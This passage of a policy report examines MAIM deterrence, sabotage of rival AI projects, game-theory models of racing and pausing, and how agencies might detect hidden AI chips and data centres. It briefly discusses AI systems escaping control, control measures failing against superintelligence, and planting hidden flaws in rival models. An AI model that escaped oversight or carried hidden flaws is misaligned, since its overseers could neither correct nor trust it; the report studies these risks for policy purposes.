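Hendrycks and Khoja reject much of this comparison. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. They prefer the parallel with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that acts first doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible.

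Hendrycks and Khoja are right about survival and mostly right about the culprit. The other five differences still matter, and acting early makes some of them more serious. An officer who sees missiles on radar knows that an attack has begun, but one who wants to stop a superintelligence has to judge what an unfinished project will become. The point about culprits also fits badly with another part of the reply, where they suggest that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get the warning if its engineers blame the failed training run on a software fault, so the saboteur has to let the target know who did it and why.

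Michael Mazarr of RAND, who had earlier criticised MAIM there with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay able and ready to strike first. A president who trusted his nuclear forces to survive an attack could wait out a false alarm, but under MAIM, a president who waits might lose the chance to act.

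### A line that others can see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies general deterrence theory to the proposal. To deter an action, a state must draw a line that its rival can't avoid crossing on the way to that action. It must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and to see when the rival crosses it. The rival must believe that the state is able and willing to respond. The response must harm the rival more than the action would benefit it, and the rival's leaders must care about that harm.

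Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, but a company can get there gradually. Suppose AI systems do 30% of a company's research in spring, 50% by autumn and 70% the following spring, while its staff check less and less of the work. No single month would look like the right time for Beijing to bomb the data centre. Deterrence theorists call advancing in small steps like this "salami slicing".

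The dangerous ability is also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that writes better software will probably do better AI research too, so there may be no special project to forbid. Even a finished model can gain new abilities when somebody gives it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this objection. How much intelligence agencies could discover depends on satellites, informants and chip records.

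Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing the line unless it can detect the crossing, and for that it needs inspections. The state could demand inspections by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that looks more like blackmail than deterrence, and the target would have good reason to resist.

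In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Europe, where Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and is probably more careful as a result.

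The examples of the power grid and NATO answer the demand for a precise line, which was always too strict, but they address the problem of visibility less well. Americans would notice a blackout at once, and NATO can track an aircraft, but a company could run automated research in secret for some time. The power grid may also have stayed on for reasons other than deterrence, since a rival gains little from causing a blackout in peacetime.

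MIRI also thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If so, a state would have time to strike and perhaps to give a warning, though any long dialogue about exactly where the line lies would have to take place before the recursion began. If a recursion took weeks, MAIM would fail the *time* assumption however clear the line was.

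MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. But states would then have to give up much harmless and profitable AI along with the dangerous kind, which no leading power has been willing to do.

### The ability to carry out the threat

Sabotage might only slow a project down. MIRI notes that engineers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good version if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware have to reach many machines of different types, at sites run by different companies. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. As for open force, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related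 targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project against all this would take enough time and money to badly hurt its chances in the race. Delaney mentions a subtler possibility, that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US military unable to trust AI it had counted on for sensitive work. He also thinks a few nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere could set AI development back by years, though a government that ordered them would already be close to nuclear war.

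On this evidence, sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it permanently, which only partly satisfies the *means* assumption. A delay is useful if engineers use it to make AI safer or diplomats use it to reach an agreement, but if both sides simply repair the damage and carry on, it only postpones the catastrophe.

A state might also lose the ability to strike when it most needs it. In Mazarr's account, a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack, which would in effect give it a veto over its rival's strategy. So a state that relies on sabotage should act early, when its intelligence about the project is weakest, or risk waiting too long.

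### The will to carry it out

China might not carry out a threat to attack data centres on American soil. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. International norms also weigh against an attack, since governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Washington might not believe the threat either, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action.

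Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that officials who understand the stakes may come to see a rush to build superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. They also reject the charge that governments lack the foresight to act, arguing that spies and military hackers need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on its data centres, since they do such things even when the stakes are low.

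That answer works well for the lower steps of the ladder, which security agencies could take without new doctrine. It is weaker for the upper steps, where a head of state would have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country because of an estimate about software. People accepted the logic of MAD after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, but they have no comparable disaster involving superintelligence to learn from. Delaney notes that strikes on data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, but in that case the war itself would already have broken the *escalation* assumption.

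When Mazarr wrote, there was little sign of the necessary fear. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and would stay there. Most reports on official thinking in China described a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the most powerful model. MIRI asks why, if the incentives are already so strong, nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, only export controls. Covert sabotage would be hard to see, so its apparent absence proves little. The absence of open threats is harder to explain, because a threat can't deter a target that doesn't know about it.

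### A target that would give way

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also raised a problem that would remain even if sabotage worked perfectly. A threatened state loses its project whether it stops or carries on and is attacked, but carrying on gives it a chance of winning everything before the attack comes. If the loss is much the same either way, the state may as well carry on.

A state could also threaten other things its rival values, so that the rival would lose more than it gained from the project. Deterrence theorists call this punishment, which makes an action painful even if it succeeds. They distinguish it from denial, which convinces a rival that its action will fail, and usually consider credible denial more stable. MAIM begins as denial, but MIRI expects that it would have to become punishment if sabotage couldn't guarantee failure, with a much greater danger of war.

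Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of this, but argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to defence, and the threat would make the riskiest methods less attractive than safer ones. If the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, everyone else would know its intentions and could "consider sober next steps". They don't believe any state would press on despite this.

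The original claim for MAIM was that no state would dare to seek a monopoly. With this concession, the reply claims only that threats could slow a dangerous project and steer it towards safer methods. That may well be true, and it would have some value. But if sabotage failed against a government that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence, the next step would be hard to distinguish from war.

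Ordinary caution might help deterrence work, because leaders often avoid risking an enormous investment or a conflict even when the calculated odds favour the gamble. MIRI counts this in MAIM's favour, but warns that fear of a rival could instead push leaders to take such risks, and that a government might leave its companies alone for fear that interfering would lose the country its lead.

A better remedy is to give the target something in return for halting. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would also be willing to limit its own, provided the United States slowed down too. The United States would then get a Chinese halt in return for its own, but nothing in return if its project were sabotaged, so halting would be the smaller loss. This comes close to an arms control agreement, which Hendrycks and Khoja welcome because they see MAIM as a way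 to manage for some years until states can verify one another's restraint. Their argument that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating is among the most persuasive in the reply. It makes sabotage a way to enforce an agreement that states would still have to negotiate.

### Whether the doctrine would make war more likely

Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side grows more paranoid as it watches the other and attacks because it has misread something. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give them some support in *Against racing to AGI*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they count preventive war among the dangers of racing, and this danger doesn't depend on anyone's published doctrine. They recommend cooperation,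 with "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside it.

The reply is convincing about where the fear comes from, but a doctrine can still change what governments do about it. Under MAIM they would draw up attack plans in peacetime, leave their own projects open to attack and treat fortification as a hostile sign. A company that tightened its security against criminals might then alarm Beijing. On the other hand, a state that has heard a warning and suffered a minor cyberattack can still negotiate, which is better than a first missile strike without warning. Neither side of the debate can show from theory which effect would be larger.

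Delaney estimates that if the United States leads in AI, there is about a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%, and the chance that China sabotages American AI effectively but the United States refuses to give way is about 17%. That second outcome might involve only underground data centres and continued racing, but it also includes the wars that critics have in mind. These percentages are one researcher's judgement, and they are interesting mainly because Delaney had helped write one of the leading critiques and still gave the mechanism a real chance of working.

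Even if the threat of sabotage could deter a rival, Delaney thinks whether that would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future shared between the United States and China compared with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of conflict to get one, but the same sabotage would seem reckless to someone more hopeful about safety.

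### Riding out the transition

Critics of MAIM disagree about what should replace it. Wildeford and Delaney describe, but don't quite endorse, an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and hides their progress. This would keep open the chance of an American victory, and they call the strategy risky.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a more defensive course, which draws on the developments that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little, and develop ways to counter an adversary's military uses of AI. They want the country to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many choices open as possible.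 They do not aim to win the race or to slow it. Mueller is the RAND researcher who had criticised MAIM with Rehman and Mazarr.

Mazarr's own alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but more detailed. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could and keep investing, so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, the United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that misbehave. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

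These plans would be hard to combine with MAIM. RAND's strategists want data centres to be dispersed and hidden, but a government relying on MAIM would see such data centres as preparation for a breakout.

The choice between threatening sabotage and relying on resilience depends heavily on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps over a long period, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and lagging in others. A brilliant weapon design would still need testing and manufacture, which could take years, so no country would gain control of the world in a single moment. Countries would then have little reason to bomb a rival, and resilience would deal with most of the harm. If recursive self-improvement instead gave one country an overwhelming lead within months, good defences might not save the country that fell behind. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold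 could change his conclusion.

Resilience also does little about a foreign project that its own makers can't control. It reduces the risk of war, which helps with the *escalation* assumption, but it means no longer trying to stop such a project from outside. Mazarr wants wide investment in AI control and better intelligence on dangerous systems, and these might contain a weaker AI that escaped. They would probably fail against a superintelligence, for the reasons Swoboda and colleagues gave about shutdown. The dispersed and redundant computing that protects an industry from missiles could even make a runaway system harder to switch off.

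## Game-theory models of racing, pausing and preventive attack

Whether a government should race for superintelligence, pause or attack a rival's project depends partly on what it expects the rival to do. Game theorists study choices like this with small mathematical models called games. A game has players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A combination of actions is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own action, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

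### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

People who think governments can't avoid an AI race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Suppose two states can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 each. A promise to pause would be worthless, because each state would gain by breaking it.

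If the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, the game has the payoffs that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives for a "stag hunt". A state that expects its rival to pause now prefers to pause too, since 3 is better than 2, but a state that expects its rival to race will still race. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. This is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents one. The states don't need anyone to force them to keep a pause, but each has to be confident that the other is keeping it.

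An August 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be to turn one game into the other. Suppose the rival pauses, winning is worth 1, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, building superintelligence alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as pausing. At any higher risk, pausing is better. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. It would be as high as 50% only if leaders thought a catastrophe was no worse than winning was good. One reader objected that a leader might think about this more personally, since superintelligence could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age.

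In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar dividing line in a model they built at RAND. Each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, but both lose c if either accelerates. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma if c were 20 and a trust dilemma if c were 30.

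If the rival is already accelerating, however, a country suffers c whatever it does. So c doesn't affect its decision, and it accelerates too, even if c is enormous.

### When a worse disaster doesn't deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) builds his model around this disappearing cost and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where the cost of disaster does restrain people.

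A state that launches a nuclear first strike pays a cost I to act. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and the state gains something worth V. With probability 1 − π, it fails and the state suffers damage D when the enemy retaliates. The expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the state waits, the peace continues and its payoff is 0. The strike is therefore worthwhile only if V is above the value at which the expected payoff equals 0:

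V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the threshold is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. If D is 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,002, so a state would need to gain more from attacking when the retaliation would be worse.

In the AI race, V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, and D is the damage if it doesn't. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower, which receives a share S of the benefits if all goes well. Their expected payoffs are:

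- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower suffers D too, because an AI that has escaped control would not stop at a border. A state wants to lead once the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, leaving a threshold without D:

V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the follower gets nothing (S = 0), and I and π are as before, the threshold is 1/0.5 = 2, whatever the value of D. Suppose AGI is worth 50. When D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −50. When D is 1,000, they are −476 and −500. The leader expects a large loss from deploying in both cases, but that loss is always 24 smaller than if the rival deploys instead.

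A state that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait until V reached 102, or 1,002 with the larger D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because states in it deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. The region widens as the possible disaster gets worse. The proposition that proves this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but its conclusion is right. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument without algebra, observing that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding.

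If the model is right, a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race. Officials might conclude that D was larger than they had thought, but D does not affect their choice. The *notice* and *right threat* assumptions could then both hold, and the agencies could still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

A disaster could even speed up the race if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. If a state gives its own AI a 0.5 chance of staying under control and its rival's only 0.4, it expects deploying first to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The value of that reduction, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. Even with the smaller D, the threshold falls to (1 − 10)/0.5 = −18, so the state would deploy an AGI that brought it no benefit.

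The same calculation can favour waiting. If one state's restraint led its rival to spend longer on safety, the rival's chance of success might rise to 0.6. With V = 50 and D = 1,000, the follower could then expect −400, better than the leader's −476. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but he compares the leader and follower at the same moment, with the same π. The cancellation therefore depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system if the first state holds back.

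In the nuclear calculation, nothing happens if a state waits, but in the AI calculation, the rival deploys. If the rival would also wait, a state should compare deploying with 0, and its threshold would be 102, the same as for the nuclear strike. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore comes largely from an assumption about what the rival will do. Tan describes his model as one of a race already under way, but it is less clear whether that fits the present. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

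### When a pause pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Their paper, which has not yet undergone peer review, models a leader and a laggard that each decide once whether to race or pause. There are three possible outcomes for each state:

- a safe win, worth 1;
- a safe loss, in which the rival wins but its AI stays under control, worth 1 − W;
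- a catastrophe, worth −C to both states.

W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and when it is 0, losing safely is as good as winning. C is the harm from loss of control divided by the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means the harm is three times as large as that value.

If a racing state wins, its AI stays under control with probability s. The paper sets s at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. If a pausing state wins, the risk is zero. Both assumptions favor pausing, since nobody knows whether any delay could make superintelligence perfectly safe. The pause also ends with one side building the system, whereas Katzke and Futerman recommend a bargain in which nobody builds it.

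When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, P is 50% if there is no lead and 88% if the lead is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gains extra speed, B = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 in this case. If neither state has a lead, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

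For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give each state these expected payoffs:

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

With everything else fixed, the kind of dilemma the states face depends on C, which is how bad they think loss of control would be. When C is 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Raising C to 3 makes it a trust dilemma, in which racing is better only if the rival races.

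If the laggard pauses, the leader should pause when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the laggard races, the leader should still pause when:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's conditions are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. With W and σ as before, pausing pays in these cases:

| | Equal states | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | C above 1.6 | Any C | C above 3.6 |
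| Even if the rival races | C above 8.9 | C above 1.4 | C above 16.4 |

The leader finds it easier to pause because it will probably win anyway and has less to gain from haste. The laggard needs speed to catch up, so it would have to fear a catastrophe much more than the leader does before it agreed to pause. This goes against a common argument in American politics, that the United States leads in AI and therefore can't risk slowing down.

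In the example with a lead of 0.2, both states race if C is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. When the states are equal, any C between 1.6 and 8.9 allows both a stable pause and a stable race, so they need trust to pause across this wide range.

The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Its evidence includes warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any head of state would put C above 1.6, because a government can open a testing institute while also trying to win. More recent statements point the other way. For example, Rendall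 and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which in the model's terms means that W is close to 1.

### Why the two models disagree

Both models include a disaster that hurts everyone. Tan assumes that one state's restraint doesn't make the disaster less likely, but in Roussel and colleagues' model the danger comes from whichever state wins the race, so a careful winner prevents the disaster.

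Even in this model, a state achieves little by pausing alone. If two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses while the other races, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%, and the pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. The risk disappears only when both pause. The papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. A state that is sure its rival will race has strong reasons to race too, unless it is well ahead or extremely afraid of losing control.

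In both models, it matters whether leaders believe they could lose control of an AI. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still has some effect, because a leader gains nothing from an AI that escapes. If the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 2 to 10, and a leader certain of failure would never deploy. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the disaster alone can stop the race.

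A larger prize favours racing in both models. In the first, it pushes V above the threshold. In the second, C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of victory, so a larger prize lowers C.

The models differ most on how much the harm of coming second matters. In the suicide-region model, giving the follower a quarter of the benefits only raises the threshold from 2 to 4. When D is 100, the follower would need about 49.5% of the benefits, almost an equal split, to close the region. Modest changes help more in the moratorium model. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C is above 0.3, rather than 1.6. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the harm of losing doesn't affect the dividing line, because nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause and so nobody loses.

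### What security agencies could change

None of these models has a security agency as a player, but agencies could change the numbers that go into them.

Security agencies could supply information about a rival. In the suicide-region model, reliable evidence that the rival is years from deployment would let a state ignore the race and wait until its own system was worth the risk. But near the end of the race, a state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

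The moratorium model shows a similar problem. At C = 3, two equal states could both pause, but if intelligence then revealed that one was 0.2 behind, that state would race. At C = 5, the same discovery would make a mutual pause the only equilibrium. An agency therefore can't tell whether reporting the size of a lead will slow a race or speed it up unless it also knows how much the other side fears losing control.

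Information about whether a rival is keeping its promises is more reliably useful. Abraham and colleagues find that, in every version of their model, a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will. The *detection* assumption therefore matters for a second reason, since intelligence could reassure a government as well as warn it.

Agencies could also make racing more expensive, for example by enforcing export controls on chips. In the suicide-region model, raising the cost of acting from 1 to 10 raises the threshold for deploying from 2 to 20. It also raises the value at which deployment becomes worth the risk from 102 to 120, so the gap between the two is still 100. A general increase in costs can therefore delay a reckless deployment, but it doesn't make a state weigh the catastrophe properly.

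Tan proposes a penalty for only the side that deploys, such as a deposit that it loses if it releases an AI without independent safety certification. To make the deployer account for the damage to both sides, the penalty would have to be 2D. He accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller penalties would still help. A government could impose such a penalty on a company, but no authority could collect one from the United States or China.

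Between great powers, the nearest substitute is a threat of sanctions or sabotage, and its effect depends on how likely the target thinks it is to be carried out. With D = 100, a penalty of 200 would raise the threshold to 202. If the target put that likelihood at only 50%, the penalty would count as 100 and the threshold would be 102.

Sabotage that only slows a project could still help. In the RAND example, a country with a careful rival gained 24 by accelerating. If expected sabotage raised the careful rival's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4, that gain would fall to 8. With a shared cost of 20, this would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The result supports the more modest case for MAIM. But sabotage has this effect only if the saboteur can tell which projects are reckless, because a country that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to be careful.

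### When fear makes an attack more attractive

The nuclear threshold of 102 or 1,002 holds only if a state loses nothing by waiting. A government that fears a rival's AI project would expect to lose something. If it expected to lose 400 because of the project, it would subtract 400 from the numerator. With D = 1,000, the threshold for attacking would fall from 1,002 to (501 − 400)/0.5 = 202. An agency that convinces its leaders of the danger abroad may therefore help with *right threat* but make *escalation* harder to avoid.

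The formula also understates the risk of attacking an AI project. In the nuclear version, a successful strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. But a strike that destroyed every important data centre in a country would leave its missiles intact, so the attacker could suffer D even if the strike succeeded.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, models sabotage more directly. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game, each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

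### Inputs that nobody has measured

Root finds that repeating the game makes matters worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can help if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Both results can be correct because the models use different payoffs. The mathematics can show what a set of assumptions implies, but not which assumptions describe Washington and Beijing.

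That is especially hard with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it can't easily be counted like planes or missiles, and current assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. The value of W is also in dispute, because analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces.

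The models also treat each country as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics, citing an American president who faces an election every four years. An intelligence service might put C at 5 while the president puts it at 1. The country would then race unless the service could change the president's mind, and none of these models covers whether it could.

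## What agencies could detect, disrupt or shut down

Even a president who believed every warning about AI would need agencies that could find a dangerous project and stop it in time. Since 2024, engineers and policy researchers have studied how agencies might do this, mostly for a future treaty under which states would limit AI and check on one another. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own work on the problem says that governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do under such a treaty. An agency acting without a treaty would want the same information but have fewer ways to get it.

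These studies usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022.

### What a large project gives away

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the operator needs large cooling equipment. This equipment leaves traces, as do the buildings, engineers and fast connections between machines that the cluster also needs.

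| What the project needs | How an agency might notice | What the agency could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, suppliers' documents | Smuggled chips, or small purchases by many buyers |
| Electricity | Utility records, images of power plants | Private generators, or use that resembles other industry |
| Buildings | Satellite and aerial images, building permits | Small sites and underground ones |
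| Cooling | Infrared images, visible cooling towers | Equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| Staff | Informants, whistleblowers, employment records | A small and loyal team |
| Network traffic | Intercepted communications, hacking | A site with no outside connections |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by whose cooperation they require. A government can photograph a foreign site from space without anyone's permission. It needs the other state's consent to inspect the building, and it will probably need chip makers to build in activity logs if it wants to learn what the chips inside have been used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that surveillance aircraft need access to airspace and that power monitoring needs help from the utilities. Large states are the most likely to own a big secret project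 and the best able to refuse all of these requests.

### Following the chips

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre and halt production in an emergency. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

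Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, which would be enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located only 15% of the chips in particular facilities, though it limited its search to large sites that public sources could confirm. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that its searches may miss many data centres below 100 MW, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses the computers inside. A well-funded intelligence agency could add intercepted messages and informants to these public sources, so it could find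 at least as much as Epoch has.

Smuggling also makes it harder for American agencies to count China's chips, though a smuggled chip may well end up in an ordinary commercial data centre. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for about 300,000.

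The United States and China would find more of the world's AI chips if they cooperated. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal for the two countries to control AI chips jointly. It reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips out of 20.2 million, or 1.5 million if the world's stock grew to 100 million. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it. These are forecasters' judgements about a hypothetical agreement, but they suggest that a search that finds nearly every chip could still miss a very large project.

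### Finding the buildings

Satellite images are most useful for sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers can fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

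An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and an analyst would see nothing unusual in a photograph of it.

The best evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his test and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. With more effort or better satellites, agencies might find smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one layer of evidence to check against other sources, which is probably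 right.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Analysts could search for large, steady loads, but refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have them too. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 MW. Analysts would also have many more sites to check if they were looking for smaller data centres. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A state might also avoid these records by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carrier reactors produce more than enough to power 100,000 H100 chips.

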